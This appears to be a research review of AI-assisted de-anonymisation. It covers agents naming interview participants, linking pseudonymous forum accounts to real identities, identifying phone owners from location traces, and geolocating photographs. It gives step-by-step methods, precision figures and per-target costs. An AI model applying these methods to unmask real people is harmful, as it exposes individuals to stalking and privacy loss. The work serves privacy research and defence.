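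The agents' main difficulty was getting the target's name to appear in their search results. Once it appeared, they identified the target 91.2% of the time, and every configuration exceeded 88% except Llama-4 Maverick, at 80.2%. But even GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting, which had the best search results, found a page with the target's name for only 53.3% of the interviews. With reasoning turned off, the same model found the name for 42.0%, and its accuracy fell from 48.1% to 38.9%. More reasoning seems to help partly because the agent searches better, including by looking up the name of someone it suspects is the target. Across models, though, more searching did not reliably help, and some slow configurations did no better than fast ones.

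When the right name was in the results but the agent didn't choose it, the agent named a wrong person in 81.6% of cases rather than abstaining.

### Keeping only confident answers

The agents rated their confidence in each name, which lets an attacker filter a list that would otherwise be unusable because most of its names are wrong. For six of the search-enabled configurations, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names marked "high" or "very high". The filter requires no extra investigation, because the agent supplies the ratings with its answer.

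The filter also lowers recall, keeping between 17% and 92% of the correct names depending on the configuration. Kimi K3, one of the better cases, gave a high-confidence name for 39.4% of the interviews. Nearly all of those names were correct, so an attacker could have acted on more than a third of the interviews with few mistakes.

Removing search affects confidence differently in different models. Kimi K3 made fewer confident claims without search, giving high-confidence names for only 12.3% of the interviews, but over 93% of those names were still correct. Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated 61% of its names high-confidence, up from 15%, while the precision of its "very high" ratings fell from 99% to 55%.

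The same rating can also mean different things across models. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "very high" were correct 97% of the time, but those it rated "high" were correct only 44% of the time. An attacker therefore has to test a model on people whose identities are already known before relying on its ratings.

Even a well-tested threshold may fail on real interviews. Every AgentDoxx subject has a findable web page, but many of Anthropic's participants may not, and an agent could confidently name the wrong person when the right one can't be found. In Wen and Li's review of the real interviews, the agent had named a person in 72, and 30 of those failed the repeated-run test. That review used GPT-5.4-mini, which wasn't among the 15 configurations, so the difference may partly reflect the model.

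### Who the test subjects were

The people in AgentDoxx had introduced themselves to strangers on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors. People this public are easier to find than most, and models are more likely to have read about them during training. The no-search results in particular probably wouldn't hold for someone like Ruth Calder, whose name might appear only in a licence register and a club newsletter.

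A second advantage is that each interview draws on web pages an agent can later find, so the clues are true, public and often worded much as they are online. The model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many facts as it naturally could, and it included about half of those collected. Real people, by contrast, misremember dates, describe their work loosely and mention things that no website records.

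Wen and Li say that their figures are not an estimate of the risk to the general population. Results from the real interviews support this, with 3.4% matched compared with almost half in AgentDoxx, although the review of the real interviews also used a different model and a stricter test. AgentDoxx is more useful for comparing models and for separating search from memory, which the real data doesn't allow. To prevent misuse, the researchers have not released the interviews or the answers, so outsiders can't yet repeat the comparison.

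In both datasets, academics were easier to identify than other people. In AgentDoxx, the configurations correctly named an average of 51% of professors with high confidence, compared with 6% of actors. Among the real interviews, Wen and Li confirmed matches at a higher rate for scientists than for the other two groups, and for only three of the 125 creative professionals. They suggest that a professor's university, research area and publications are all indexed online and together point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. But the actors' interviews also contained fewer of the known facts about them, an average of 25% compared with 44% for journalists, because film roles seldom come up in a conversation about AI at work. The interview questions may therefore partly explain why actors seemed harder to identify.

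## Linking pseudonymous forum accounts to real people

Anthropic's interviews lasted about 15 minutes, whereas a forum account can contain ten years of remarks about jobs, cities, pets and politics. But nobody can check a guess about someone who has stayed anonymous, and unmasking that person could harm them, so Lermen and colleagues used accounts whose owners had revealed who they were. They removed the revealing details and tested whether language models could link the accounts to their owners again. They also split single accounts in two and tried to match the halves.

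### An agent on the open web

The largest agent test used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public bios. A language model summarised each user's posts, then removed anything that would lead straight to the user in a web search, such as a personal website, a social media handle or a code repository. It replaced the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions. It kept universities, hobbies, local cafés and even colleagues' names, because searching for these would not lead straight to the user. An agent with web search then received the edited summary and had to name the user.

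The researchers repeated the test on two small groups of Reddit users. The first was academics whose usernames contained their real names, and the second was people on a software-engineering careers forum who had posted their LinkedIn address to get feedback on their résumés.

| Group | Targets | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
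| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit career forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |

After the links were removed, many career forum users' comments were general talk about software that mentioned no employer or project, so the agent mostly abstained. It guessed more often with the academics and made more mistakes, perhaps because several people in one department can share a research field. It named only 18 academics, so its true precision for them could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%.

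Each profile cost between $1 and $4. For the Hacker News group, that works out at roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

### The four-step pipeline

The agent was poorly suited to studying how the attack works. It produced only one precision figure and one recall figure for each group, so the researchers couldn't see how the two trade off. A commercial search engine also did part of the work, and they couldn't separate its contribution from the model's.

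They therefore built a pipeline, a program that runs the same four steps in the same order for every target. It is not an agent, because although language models handle much of the processing within the steps, no model chooses a tool, decides what to look for next or returns to an earlier step. All the candidates come from a pool the attacker collected beforehand. The pipeline's structure resembles that of the 2008 Netflix attack, with language models replacing most of the formula.

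| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Everything an account has posted | A short profile, such as "electrician, builds radios, keeps two dogs" |
| Search | That profile and the profiles of all candidates | A shortlist of the most similar candidates |
| Reason | The profile and the shortlist | The best candidate, or in some versions none |
| Calibrate | The proposed match | A confidence score, which decides whether the attacker names anyone |

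The search step relies on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose Ruth Calder writes under a pseudonym about rewiring old houses and repairing shortwave sets, and her professional profile lists an electrician's license and amateur radio. The two texts share almost no words, but their embeddings would be similar.

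To measure closeness, the program treats each list as an arrow and computes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. If each embedding had two numbers instead of thousands, Calder's forum profile might be (0.8, 0.6) and her professional profile (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A chef's profile at (0.6, −0.8) would score 0 against Calder's forum profile. The program computes each candidate's embedding only once, so it can search tens of thousands of candidates with little computation.

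Similarity is a crude guide, because another electrician with a radio may be just as close. In one of the Reddit tests, the nearest candidate was the right one for only about 60% of targets, but the nearest 15 included the right one for about 80%. In the reasoning step, a model reads this shortlist and can find mismatches, such as a candidate with the right trade who lives in the wrong city. It can't recover anyone the search left off the list.

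An attacker can rank all proposed matches by confidence score and accept only those above a chosen cutoff. As with the confidence ratings in AgentDoxx, a higher cutoff raises precision but lowers recall. This works only if correct matches tend to score higher than incorrect ones, and embedding similarity does not meet this requirement. When the researchers ranked 10,000 targets by the similarity of their nearest candidate, the half that had a true match ranked barely higher than the half that had none. They therefore used scores from language models and reported recall at a fixed precision, meaning the share of targets an attacker can identify while keeping, say, 99% of the names correct.

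### From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account

In the first pipeline test, the attacker reverses the agent's task, starting with a known person and looking for their pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, again with the identifying details removed. One model chose from the 100 nearest candidates, and a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, checked the choice.

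For comparison, the researchers adapted the 2008 method. They described each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and gave rare attributes more weight. The table shows recall.

| Method | At 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
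| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Reasoning doubles recall at 90% precision and increases it tenfold at 99%. It matters most to an attacker who must avoid mistakes, because a similarity score fails to rule out plausible but wrong matches.

The comparison with the 2008 method doesn't isolate the value of a model's judgement. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their attack for star ratings with dates, and a checklist of 332 attributes discards most of what people write. The 0.1% result shows that the older approach handles free text badly.

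A single confident mistake can also change the 45.1% figure a lot, because it represents about 445 correct matches and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones. In their separate analysis of pool sizes, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% at the same precision with the full pool. A range from a third to almost a half is a safer estimate.

### Film fans and split histories

The second test was fairer to the older method. It used 9,781 Reddit users who in 2024 had posted both in the main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each user's posts in the main community and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts. A language model extracted film titles, dates and estimated ratings from the posts, and both methods used this data.

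At 99% precision, the pipeline achieved 2.8% recall, compared with 0% for the 2008 method. At 90% precision, the pipeline's recall was 8.5%. Recall was low because almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places, and the model had to guess most ratings from the tone of a comment. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one shared film to 48.1% for the 241 users with ten or more.

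Even here the comparison may favour the pipeline, because it can use written remarks that a formula comparing only star ratings and dates can't. In the paper's invented example, the model matches two accounts because both praise the same actor in the same rooftop scene.

For the third test, the researchers split 5,000 Reddit histories into an earlier and a later part, discarding a year of comments in between so that the parts wouldn't discuss the same news. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one. They then added 5,000 unrelated accounts to the later parts. Models reduced hundreds of comments to a list of lasting traits, such as a city, a profession or an unusual pet. The older method compared the communities each account had posted in.

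This test also scored confidence differently, by having a model judge which of two proposed matches was more plausible. In each of 15 rounds, the model made about 2,500 comparisons between matches with similar win-loss records, and the results gave each match a rating, as in a chess tournament. This takes about 37,500 comparisons in total, while comparing every pair would take over 12 million.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% |
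|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search only | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The tournament puts the existing matches in a better order but finds no new ones. This almost doubles recall at 99% precision, because the attacker can accept more matches before more than 1% of them are wrong. The tournament needs many targets to compare, so it doesn't help an attacker trying to identify one person. On the film data, a tournament run by a small model did worse than the strong model's own confidence scores.

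Both Reddit tests measure linkage, not re-identification, and they are easier than linking two accounts that a person has deliberately kept apart. In the split histories, every user had written at least 200 comments over at least three years and had no reason to change their habits halfway through.

### A million candidates

Larger pools contain more lookalikes. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the pool size N:

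recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N.

Each tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points, and recall would be about 45% with a million candidates. A similar calculation for the split histories gives about 35%.

The LinkedIn estimate extrapolates to a pool 11 times larger than any the researchers tested. The Reddit estimate extrapolates 100 times beyond the data from three pool sizes, and the researchers warn of large margins of error. The gradual decline in the measured range is good evidence that a pool of 89,000 offers little protection, but weaker evidence about a whole platform, where the shortlist may more often omit the right person.

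### When most targets have no match

The results so far assume that every target has a match in the pool. An attacker who feeds in 10,000 forum accounts usually doesn't know how many of their owners are in the pool. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) calls this an "open-set" problem, meaning that the true author may not be in the pool.

Lermen and colleagues show how precision depends on π, the share of targets that have a match:

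precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f).

Here t is recall among the matchable targets, m is the share of matchable targets that the attacker names wrongly, and f is the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker names anyone. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 targets, with t = 50%, m = 2% and f = 2%.

| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
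| 50% | 2,500 | 200 | 93% |
| 10% | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| 1% | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The attacker is equally skilled in every row and always names 200 wrong people. The number of correct names shrinks from row to row, until almost everyone the attacker names is the wrong person.

An attacker can lower f by accepting only the most convincing matches. To test this, the researchers ran the split-history attack, without the tournament, on another 5,000 accounts that had no match. They estimate that the attack would find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

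That estimate rests on a test of only 5,000 accounts. With matches so rare, 90% precision at 9% recall requires f to be about one in a million. A single false name among the 5,000 would have reduced precision to about 4%, so the estimate must come from a cut-off at which the test produced no false names. The formula then treats f as zero. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be about 1.5%. On this cautious reading, the data support 90% precision at 9% recall only when at least about 6% of the targets have a match. Lermen and colleagues call their conclusion a conjecture and say that the measure varies widely when matches are rare.

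### People who don't want to be found

Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in a forum bio isn't hiding their identity. A reader raised this objection under the researchers' online summary of the work, and CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* includes the same caveat. People who need anonymity may avoid naming their city, discuss their hobbies on separate accounts or plant false details.

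Lermen and colleagues accept that this affects recall, and they describe their edited Hacker News profiles as much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. But they see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker should make more wrong guesses about an average person than about the people in the tests. An attacker that finds less evidence abstains more often, and the names it does give should still be mostly right.

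*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the Reddit account behind a single comment without web access, tools or a list of candidates. The users were not selected for revealing who they were. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of comments. Its accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year, and 2% for those with none. Across all the kinds of writing in the study, only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The share was 5.1% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so good calibration depends on the model.

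However, precision can fall even when the error rate stays constant. Suppose the attacker in the last example targets more careful people and still names a wrong person for 2% of them, but correctly identifies only 5% instead of 50%. Even if everyone has a match, precision drops from 96% to 71%. The attacker would need a stricter cut-off to restore precision, but has no known answers for truly hidden accounts with which to calibrate it. The agent's results also varied between groups, although the 72% precision for academics comes from too few people to be conclusive.

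Researchers could recruit volunteers instead of relying on people who had already revealed their identities online, though volunteers are self-selected too. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, but for a different task, compiling dossiers.

Prolific users may also be easier to find because models were trained on their posts. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't explain all their results, because the results improved with more reasoning effort. Tests by Desai and colleagues weaken that argument. The models had only their memory and a single comment to work from, and extra effort helped most with accounts that a model remembered slightly. Fable 5.2's accuracy on those accounts rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest. Reasoning can therefore help retrieve faint memories. Deleting old posts wouldn't remove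 what existing models have learned from them.

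## Naming the owner of a phone from its location trace

A location trace can identify someone who has never posted anything, unlike the people in the earlier cases, who had all written or said something about themselves. Many phone apps send the phone's position to advertising companies, and data brokers acquire, bundle and resell these records. Almost any commercial app can be a source, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, an overview by the German news site netzpolitik.org. Each record contains a time, a position and an advertising identifier, which is a code that Apple or Google assigns to the phone. It usually doesn't include the owner's name, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026).

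Location data is easy to get. In *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, Meineck and Dachwitz describe a set of 3.6 billion location points from Germany, covering about two months of late 2023 and around 11 million identifiers. A Florida broker gave it to the reporters for free as a preview of a subscription costing about $14,000.

The identifier links all the points from one phone, and de Montjoye and colleagues found that a few of those points are usually enough to make the trace unique. The home and workplace are the most useful places for naming the phone's owner. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey of the field, describes an attack that groups the points into frequently visited places, then labels the most visited place overnight as home and the most visited place during working hours as work. This rule would confuse the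 home and workplace of a nurse on night shifts. For Ruth Calder, the invented electrician, it might find a home but no workplace, since she could be wiring a different building every week.

A person's home and workplace together match far fewer people than either does alone. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge calculated how many people in the American workforce share the same pair. If an attacker knows only the counties, the median is 34,980 people. It falls to 21 with census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents each, and to 1 with census blocks, the smallest unit.

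### Krumm's drivers

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tested how often a fixed program could find a driver's name from a location trace. He used at least two weeks of GPS data from each of 172 drivers whose names and addresses he knew, recruited from Microsoft staff and their families. Receivers in the cars recorded a point about every six seconds while the car was moving.

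Krumm tried four rules for finding a driver's home. The most accurate took the median position of each day's last destination before 3 a.m., and for half of the drivers this estimate was within 61 metres of their real home. The program then looked up the estimated position in a free online phone directory and took the nearest listing. Depending on the rule, it correctly named between two and nine of the 172 drivers (about 5% at best).

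Krumm attributed much of the failure to two causes. One was reverse geocoding, which converts a position into a street address. The software estimated house numbers from the addresses at the street corners, so it would place number 150 halfway between 100 and 200 even if one large garden took up half the street. It converted only 1.2% of all recorded points to the driver's own address, although people spend more of their time at home than that. Even the best rule produced the right address for only 22 drivers.

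The directory also limited the attack. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, he found the right name for only 33% of them, so even a perfect home-finding rule would have failed to name two-thirds of the drivers. The directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses and a different name for 11%, and the remaining 13% were in buildings with several homes.

The program also could not distinguish its few correct names from the many wrong ones. Krumm expected that more sophisticated attacks could estimate their own uncertainty and identify the inferences most likely to be right.

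### From coordinates to a person

In June 2026, Thees, Müller and Templ published a test in which an AI agent named people from location traces. They recruited 43 consenting people in Switzerland and simulated a trace for each, with points at and around the person's real home and work addresses. An off-the-shelf coding agent with web search then tried to name each person using only public sources. The agent worked through a fixed sequence of stages, but chose its own searches and judged what it found.

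Suppose an invented phone spends its nights in a Swiss village and its weekdays at a veterinary laboratory. The attack would run as follows.

1. Find the anchors. The agent works out from the times and positions where the phone's owner probably lives and works.
2. Find the addresses. It turns the two positions into a street address in the village and the address of the laboratory.
3. Check the building. It looks up the home address in Switzerland's Federal Register of Buildings and Dwellings, which lists each building's type and its number of dwellings. A detached house points to one household, while a block of 12 flats leaves at least 12.
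4. Rank the candidates. It searches directories and other public sources for people at the address and orders them by how well they fit.
5. Seek independent corroboration. A directory entry shows only that someone lives in the house. A staff page that lists the same person at the laboratory supports the match.
6. Name someone or halt. If the agent can't separate the residents or confirm a candidate, it reports only the household or names nobody.

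Krumm's program took the nearest listing even when the car stood outside an apartment block. The third stage addresses this problem, and it is especially useful when few people live in a house. Swissinfo reports that one or two people live in 55% of Switzerland's single-family homes.

### Eighteen names

Thees and colleagues classed 25 participants as individually identifiable by an attacker, two as traceable only to their household, and the other 16 as not identifiable. The table compares these categories with the agent's answers.

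| What was possible | Named a person | Found only a household | Named nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Identify the household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Identify nobody | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agent named 19 people and was right about 18, a precision of 95%. It correctly named 42% of all participants, or 72% of those it could have named. With so few people, the true precision could be anywhere from about 74% to almost 100%, and the true value of the 72% figure could be from about 51% to 88%. The researchers ran each case only once, so they don't know how much the answers would vary between runs.

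The paper compares its agent's 72% with Krumm's 5%, but this overstates the improvement because the 72% covers only participants who could be found, while Krumm's figure covers all of his drivers. Among all participants, the improvement is from 5% to 42%. Among those who could be found, it is from roughly 16% to 72%, since Krumm's program named at most nine of the 57 or so drivers whom the directory listed at their own address.

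The improvement is large either way, but it isn't all due to the agent. Geocoders and directories have improved since 2007, and the simulated points surrounded the right building, whereas Krumm's drivers sometimes parked some distance from home. Thees and colleagues didn't run a conventional program on their own traces, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from a language model's judgement.

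An attempt cost $2.24 on average, or about $5.35 per correct name. Attempts took 17 minutes on average, ranging from about 12 to 29. The researchers ran four at a time and finished all 43 within a day.

The researchers measured how long the agent took and what it cost, but not how a human analyst would do. They expect that a person would need longer, perhaps much longer without specialised tools, and would have to pay attention throughout. They think the agent's decisive advantage is that it is cheap, runs many cases at once and needs nobody to watch it, rather than its speed on a single case.

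Low cost matters most to an attacker who can choose targets by location. In a Belgian dataset, netzpolitik.org and its partners counted 264 devices at the headquarters of the European Commission. Trying to identify the owners of all of them, at $2.24 each, would cost about $590, though the success rate in Belgium might be quite different.

### Where the agent stopped

The agent failed to name seven people it could have named. It placed two of them in the right household, which revealed at least their surname. In two of the other five cases, it found the right name but rejected it because it either couldn't verify the person's workplace or had traced the phone to a building with several dwellings.

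Gaps in public sources protected other participants. The agent named people more readily if they appeared in a public residential register, and less readily if they had little presence online. Krumm's incomplete phone directory posed the same obstacle, but an agent that can search the web has more places to look.

The agent made two outright errors. In one case, it inferred the wrong house number from the GPS points and so picked the wrong household. In the other, it incorrectly matched a name to a home address and identified a stranger as the owner of the trace.

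### From 43 volunteers to millions of phones

The participants were a convenience sample, and they seem to have been easier to find than most Swiss residents. Twenty-one of the 43 (49%) lived in buildings with a single household, while figures from the Federal Statistical Office (2024) imply that single-family houses make up about 21% of Swiss dwellings. The gap is probably smaller when counting residents instead of dwellings, because houses tend to hold more people than flats, but the sample still underrepresents the apartment blocks that stop the agent.

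Precision would fall along with recall in a population where fewer people could be identified, as Lermen and colleagues' formula shows. Suppose the agent still named 72% of the identifiable people and still wrongly named someone in one of every 18 other cases. If only a tenth of the phones belonged to identifiable people, its precision would drop from 95% to 59%. The 1-in-18 rate is based on a single wrong name, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

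The simulated traces make the test cleaner than data bought from a broker would. They all came from one generator, which the researchers based on a real broker dataset but didn't calibrate against it statistically. Meineck and Dachwitz found that some identifiers and timestamps in the German data were wrong. Another netzpolitik.org report, *New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking*, found that many apps' locations were imprecise and seemed to come from IP addresses rather than GPS, and that a one-day sample is rarely enough by itself to identify anyone. Verma, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data*, compared five ways of finding homes and concluded that gaps in time and space matter more than the total number of points. A large dataset can therefore contain many phones whose owners' homes are hard to find.

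Real traces can also help the attacker, because they include more than a home and a workplace. For example, the attacker could check weekly visits to a sports hall against a club's membership list.

Journalists working by hand have shown that the method works on real broker data. Meineck and Dachwitz's team clearly identified several people, for instance from a home address in the phone book and an employer named on social media. *Datenhändler gefährden Gläubige in Deutschland*, a netzpolitik.org investigation from October 2026, follows one churchgoer's evening trail to a house whose resident is listed by name in the phone book. These cases show that some phones in such data can be traced to their owners, but not how many, because the reporters chose which trails to follow.

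Switzerland's registers may be the hardest part of the attack to replicate in other countries. Many countries have a similar building register, but without one the agent would have to guess from poorer sources how many households share an address. Directory websites also restrict automated access, and 43 attempts were too few to show how much this would hinder an attacker with thousands of targets.

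### Coarser, noisier and missing locations

Data holders can alter a trace before they release it. Krumm tested three ways of doing so and measured how much alteration it took before his program stopped finding home addresses.

| Change to the trace | Where the attack failed | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all points near the home | Within 2 km | The workplace and every other visit |
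| Add random noise to each point | About 5 km (at most one address found) | The general area of home and work |
| Round each point to a grid | 5 km | The grid squares of home and work |

Deleting the points near a person's home least affects uses such as traffic monitoring, which don't need the last stretch to the front door. Krumm centred the deleted circle on a random point near the home, because an attacker could otherwise find the house in the middle of the gap. This still leaves the workplace in the trace, and The Register (2009) quotes Golle and Partridge's warning that hiding the home may not be enough if an attacker also knows roughly where the person works.

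Noise added to location reports has to be strong because an attacker can average much of it away. Suppose a phone reports its position 400 times from the same bedroom, each time with an independent random error of about a kilometre. Averaging n such reports reduces the error by a factor of √n, here 20, so the attacker's estimate is typically off by about 50 metres. If all reports from one place were shifted by the same amount, averaging them would not reduce the error.

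Averaging many reports does not undo rounding, because every report from the bedroom is rounded to the same grid point. How well rounding protects the phone's owner depends on how many other people live in the same grid square. A 5-kilometre square may hold tens of thousands of people in a city but only a single farm in the mountains. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) cites an experiment in which certain Android apps stayed about as useful with grids of up to 5 kilometres. Krumm points out, however, that rounding or noise could ruin applications that have to match a car to a road.

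A data holder can also record fewer points. Krumm cites a study of drivers around Detroit in which recording a position every four minutes instead of every minute cut the share of plausible homes found from 85% to 40%.

None of these thresholds is a safe standard today. Krumm's program found only 13% of home addresses in the unaltered data, and a better attack would take more alteration to defeat. An agent could also identify the owner without an exact address. If the home and work areas narrow the owner to 21 people, the agent needs only 4.4 more bits of information to single out one, which an employer's staff page might supply. Thees and colleagues therefore urge data holders to use methods with formal guarantees instead of assuming that identification is too much work.

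American regulators have concentrated on the sale of location data. In May 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, announced a proposed order that would ban the broker Kochava from selling sensitive location data unless the consumer expressly agrees and has directly requested the service that uses it. Kochava's data business would also have to check that its suppliers obtained consent. According to *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), a review by the law firm Proskauer, the company would have to remove identifying or sensitive details from its older data unless it has adequate consent. An earlier order against Gravy Analytics, which the FTC (2025) finalised, makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

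Both cases centred on visits to places such as clinics and houses of worship. Removing those visits hides some of what an attacker might want to learn, but an agent can still identify the owner from their home and workplace. A ban on selling any precise location data would remove those too. KFF Health News' *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* lists six states with such bans: Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia. California's governor vetoed a bill against selling and sharing location data in September 2026, calling it "a step too far". California gives residents the right to have brokers delete their data, but KFF Health News cites a Stanford study that found only 9% of brokers complied with that law.

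## Working out where a photograph was taken

Unlike a location trace, a photograph posted online often has no coordinates. Phones embed a position in image files, but major platforms have begun to strip it out by default, according to *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). An attacker then has only the picture. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* lists the clues that players of the online game GeoGuessr use to locate pictures: road signs, vegetation, architecture and licence plates.

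### From a region to a street

Some clues can suggest a region, while others can identify a street. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote while locating photographs. When its guess was within 200 km of the true location, the model most often cited the type of environment (80% of photographs), the plants (75%) and the climate (75%). When its guess was within 1 km, it most often cited signs (69%), small street fixtures (66%) and architecture (56%).

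One photograph shows a shopping street with three shop signs, one of them barely legible. The architecture and road markings suggested an American suburb, and the mix of shops suggested Texas. All three shops have branches in one district of Austin, and the model used this to identify the street. The photograph was taken from above, and the model also proposed which apartment building the photographer was in.

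An agent can use tools to test each of these guesses. It can crop the picture to a single sign or roof, run a reverse image search for other pictures of the same place, and search the web to check whether three shops are on the same street. Without such checks, a model may settle on a famous place that only looks right. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), three models had to locate a pub in Cape Town without tools. Two mistook it for a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. One answered Wellington, and the other answered Melbourne after its reasoning became confused.

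A model's written reasoning shows only roughly what it relied on. Georgia Tech (2026) reports a test in which the best model located 90% of images correctly, compared with 96% for a team of top human players. The larger difference was in the explanations, where the human experts clearly explained how they deduced each location.

### DoxBench

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) was the main early study to measure the risk to private people. Its test set, DoxBench, contains 500 photographs that the researchers took with iPhones in six Californian metropolitan areas. They staged more than 100 scenes to resemble selfies and other everyday pictures. One group of photographs shows an identifiable person in a public place, another shows a home or its immediate surroundings, and a third shows an identifiable person at home. A few pictures show people only in reflections, because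 a stalker had once located a Japanese singer from a reflection.

The researchers compared 13 models with 268 non-experts recruited online. Their strictest measure was whether a guess fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius within which California's privacy law treats a location as "precise".

| | Gave a usable answer | Median error of the answers | Within 564 m, all photographs |
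|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert humans | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o has by far the smallest median error because it answered so few questions. To combine accuracy with willingness to answer, Luo and colleagues devised a score called GLARE:

GLARE = 100 × [H + V × log₂(A / (π × d₅₀ × d̄))], where H = −V log₂ V − (1 − V) log₂(1 − V).

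V is the share of photographs with a usable answer, A is the Earth's land area, and d₅₀ and d̄ are the median and mean errors. The fraction compares A with the area of a circle about as wide as the model's typical error, so each additional bit halves the area left to search. Before the multiplication by 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 17.0 bits, GPT-5 scores 16.3 and the humans score 13.1. The score is flawed because H adds as much as one bit for a model that answers only half of the time, even though a refusal doesn't help anyone find the photographer.

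The most dangerous photographs were also the hardest to locate. The share of guesses within 564 metres of the true location was about 11 percentage points lower for photographs of homes than for photographs of people in public places, and about another three points lower for photographs of people at home.

### What tools add

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a four-stage agent in *GEO-Detective* to test whether tools make a model more dangerous.

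1. Assess. The agent looks for landmarks, text, distinctive buildings and other clues, and scores how difficult the photograph is.
2. Investigate. It chooses among asking the model directly, reusing guidance from similar past cases, cropping out informative details and running a reverse image search.
3. Combine. It opens the pages that contain matching pictures, extracts place names and compares the scenes.
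4. Review. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, it tries another tool.

The researchers ran the agent on 1,000 Flickr photographs and compared it with its underlying model, OpenAI's o3, working alone.

| Difficulty | Photographs | Right city, o3 alone | Right city, agent | No answer, o3 alone | No answer, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 269 | 58.0% | 63.2% | 21.9% | 18.6% |
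| Moderate | 281 | 30.2% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Difficult | 349 | 9.7% | 11.7% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Very difficult | 97 | 8.2% | 9.3% | 55.7% | 28.9% |

Neither located any of the remaining four photographs. The tools raised the share of correct cities only slightly, from about 28% to 30%. Their main effect was to make the agent answer more often. On the difficult photographs, it gave about 81 more answers than o3 alone but named only seven more cities and 16 more countries correctly, so most of the additional answers were wrong. On DoxBench, the agent named the right city slightly less often than o3 alone on moderately difficult photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting more clues also brings in more misleading ones, such as British-style decorations on an American house.

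Other tests found larger gains. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave models supplementary tools, and the distance error fell by up to 30.6%. Shi and colleagues found that web search helps mainly with the last step, narrowing a general area to a precise location. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% of photographs within 1 km without web search and 11.0% with it. The share within 25 km didn't improve (39.2% without search and 37.5% with it).

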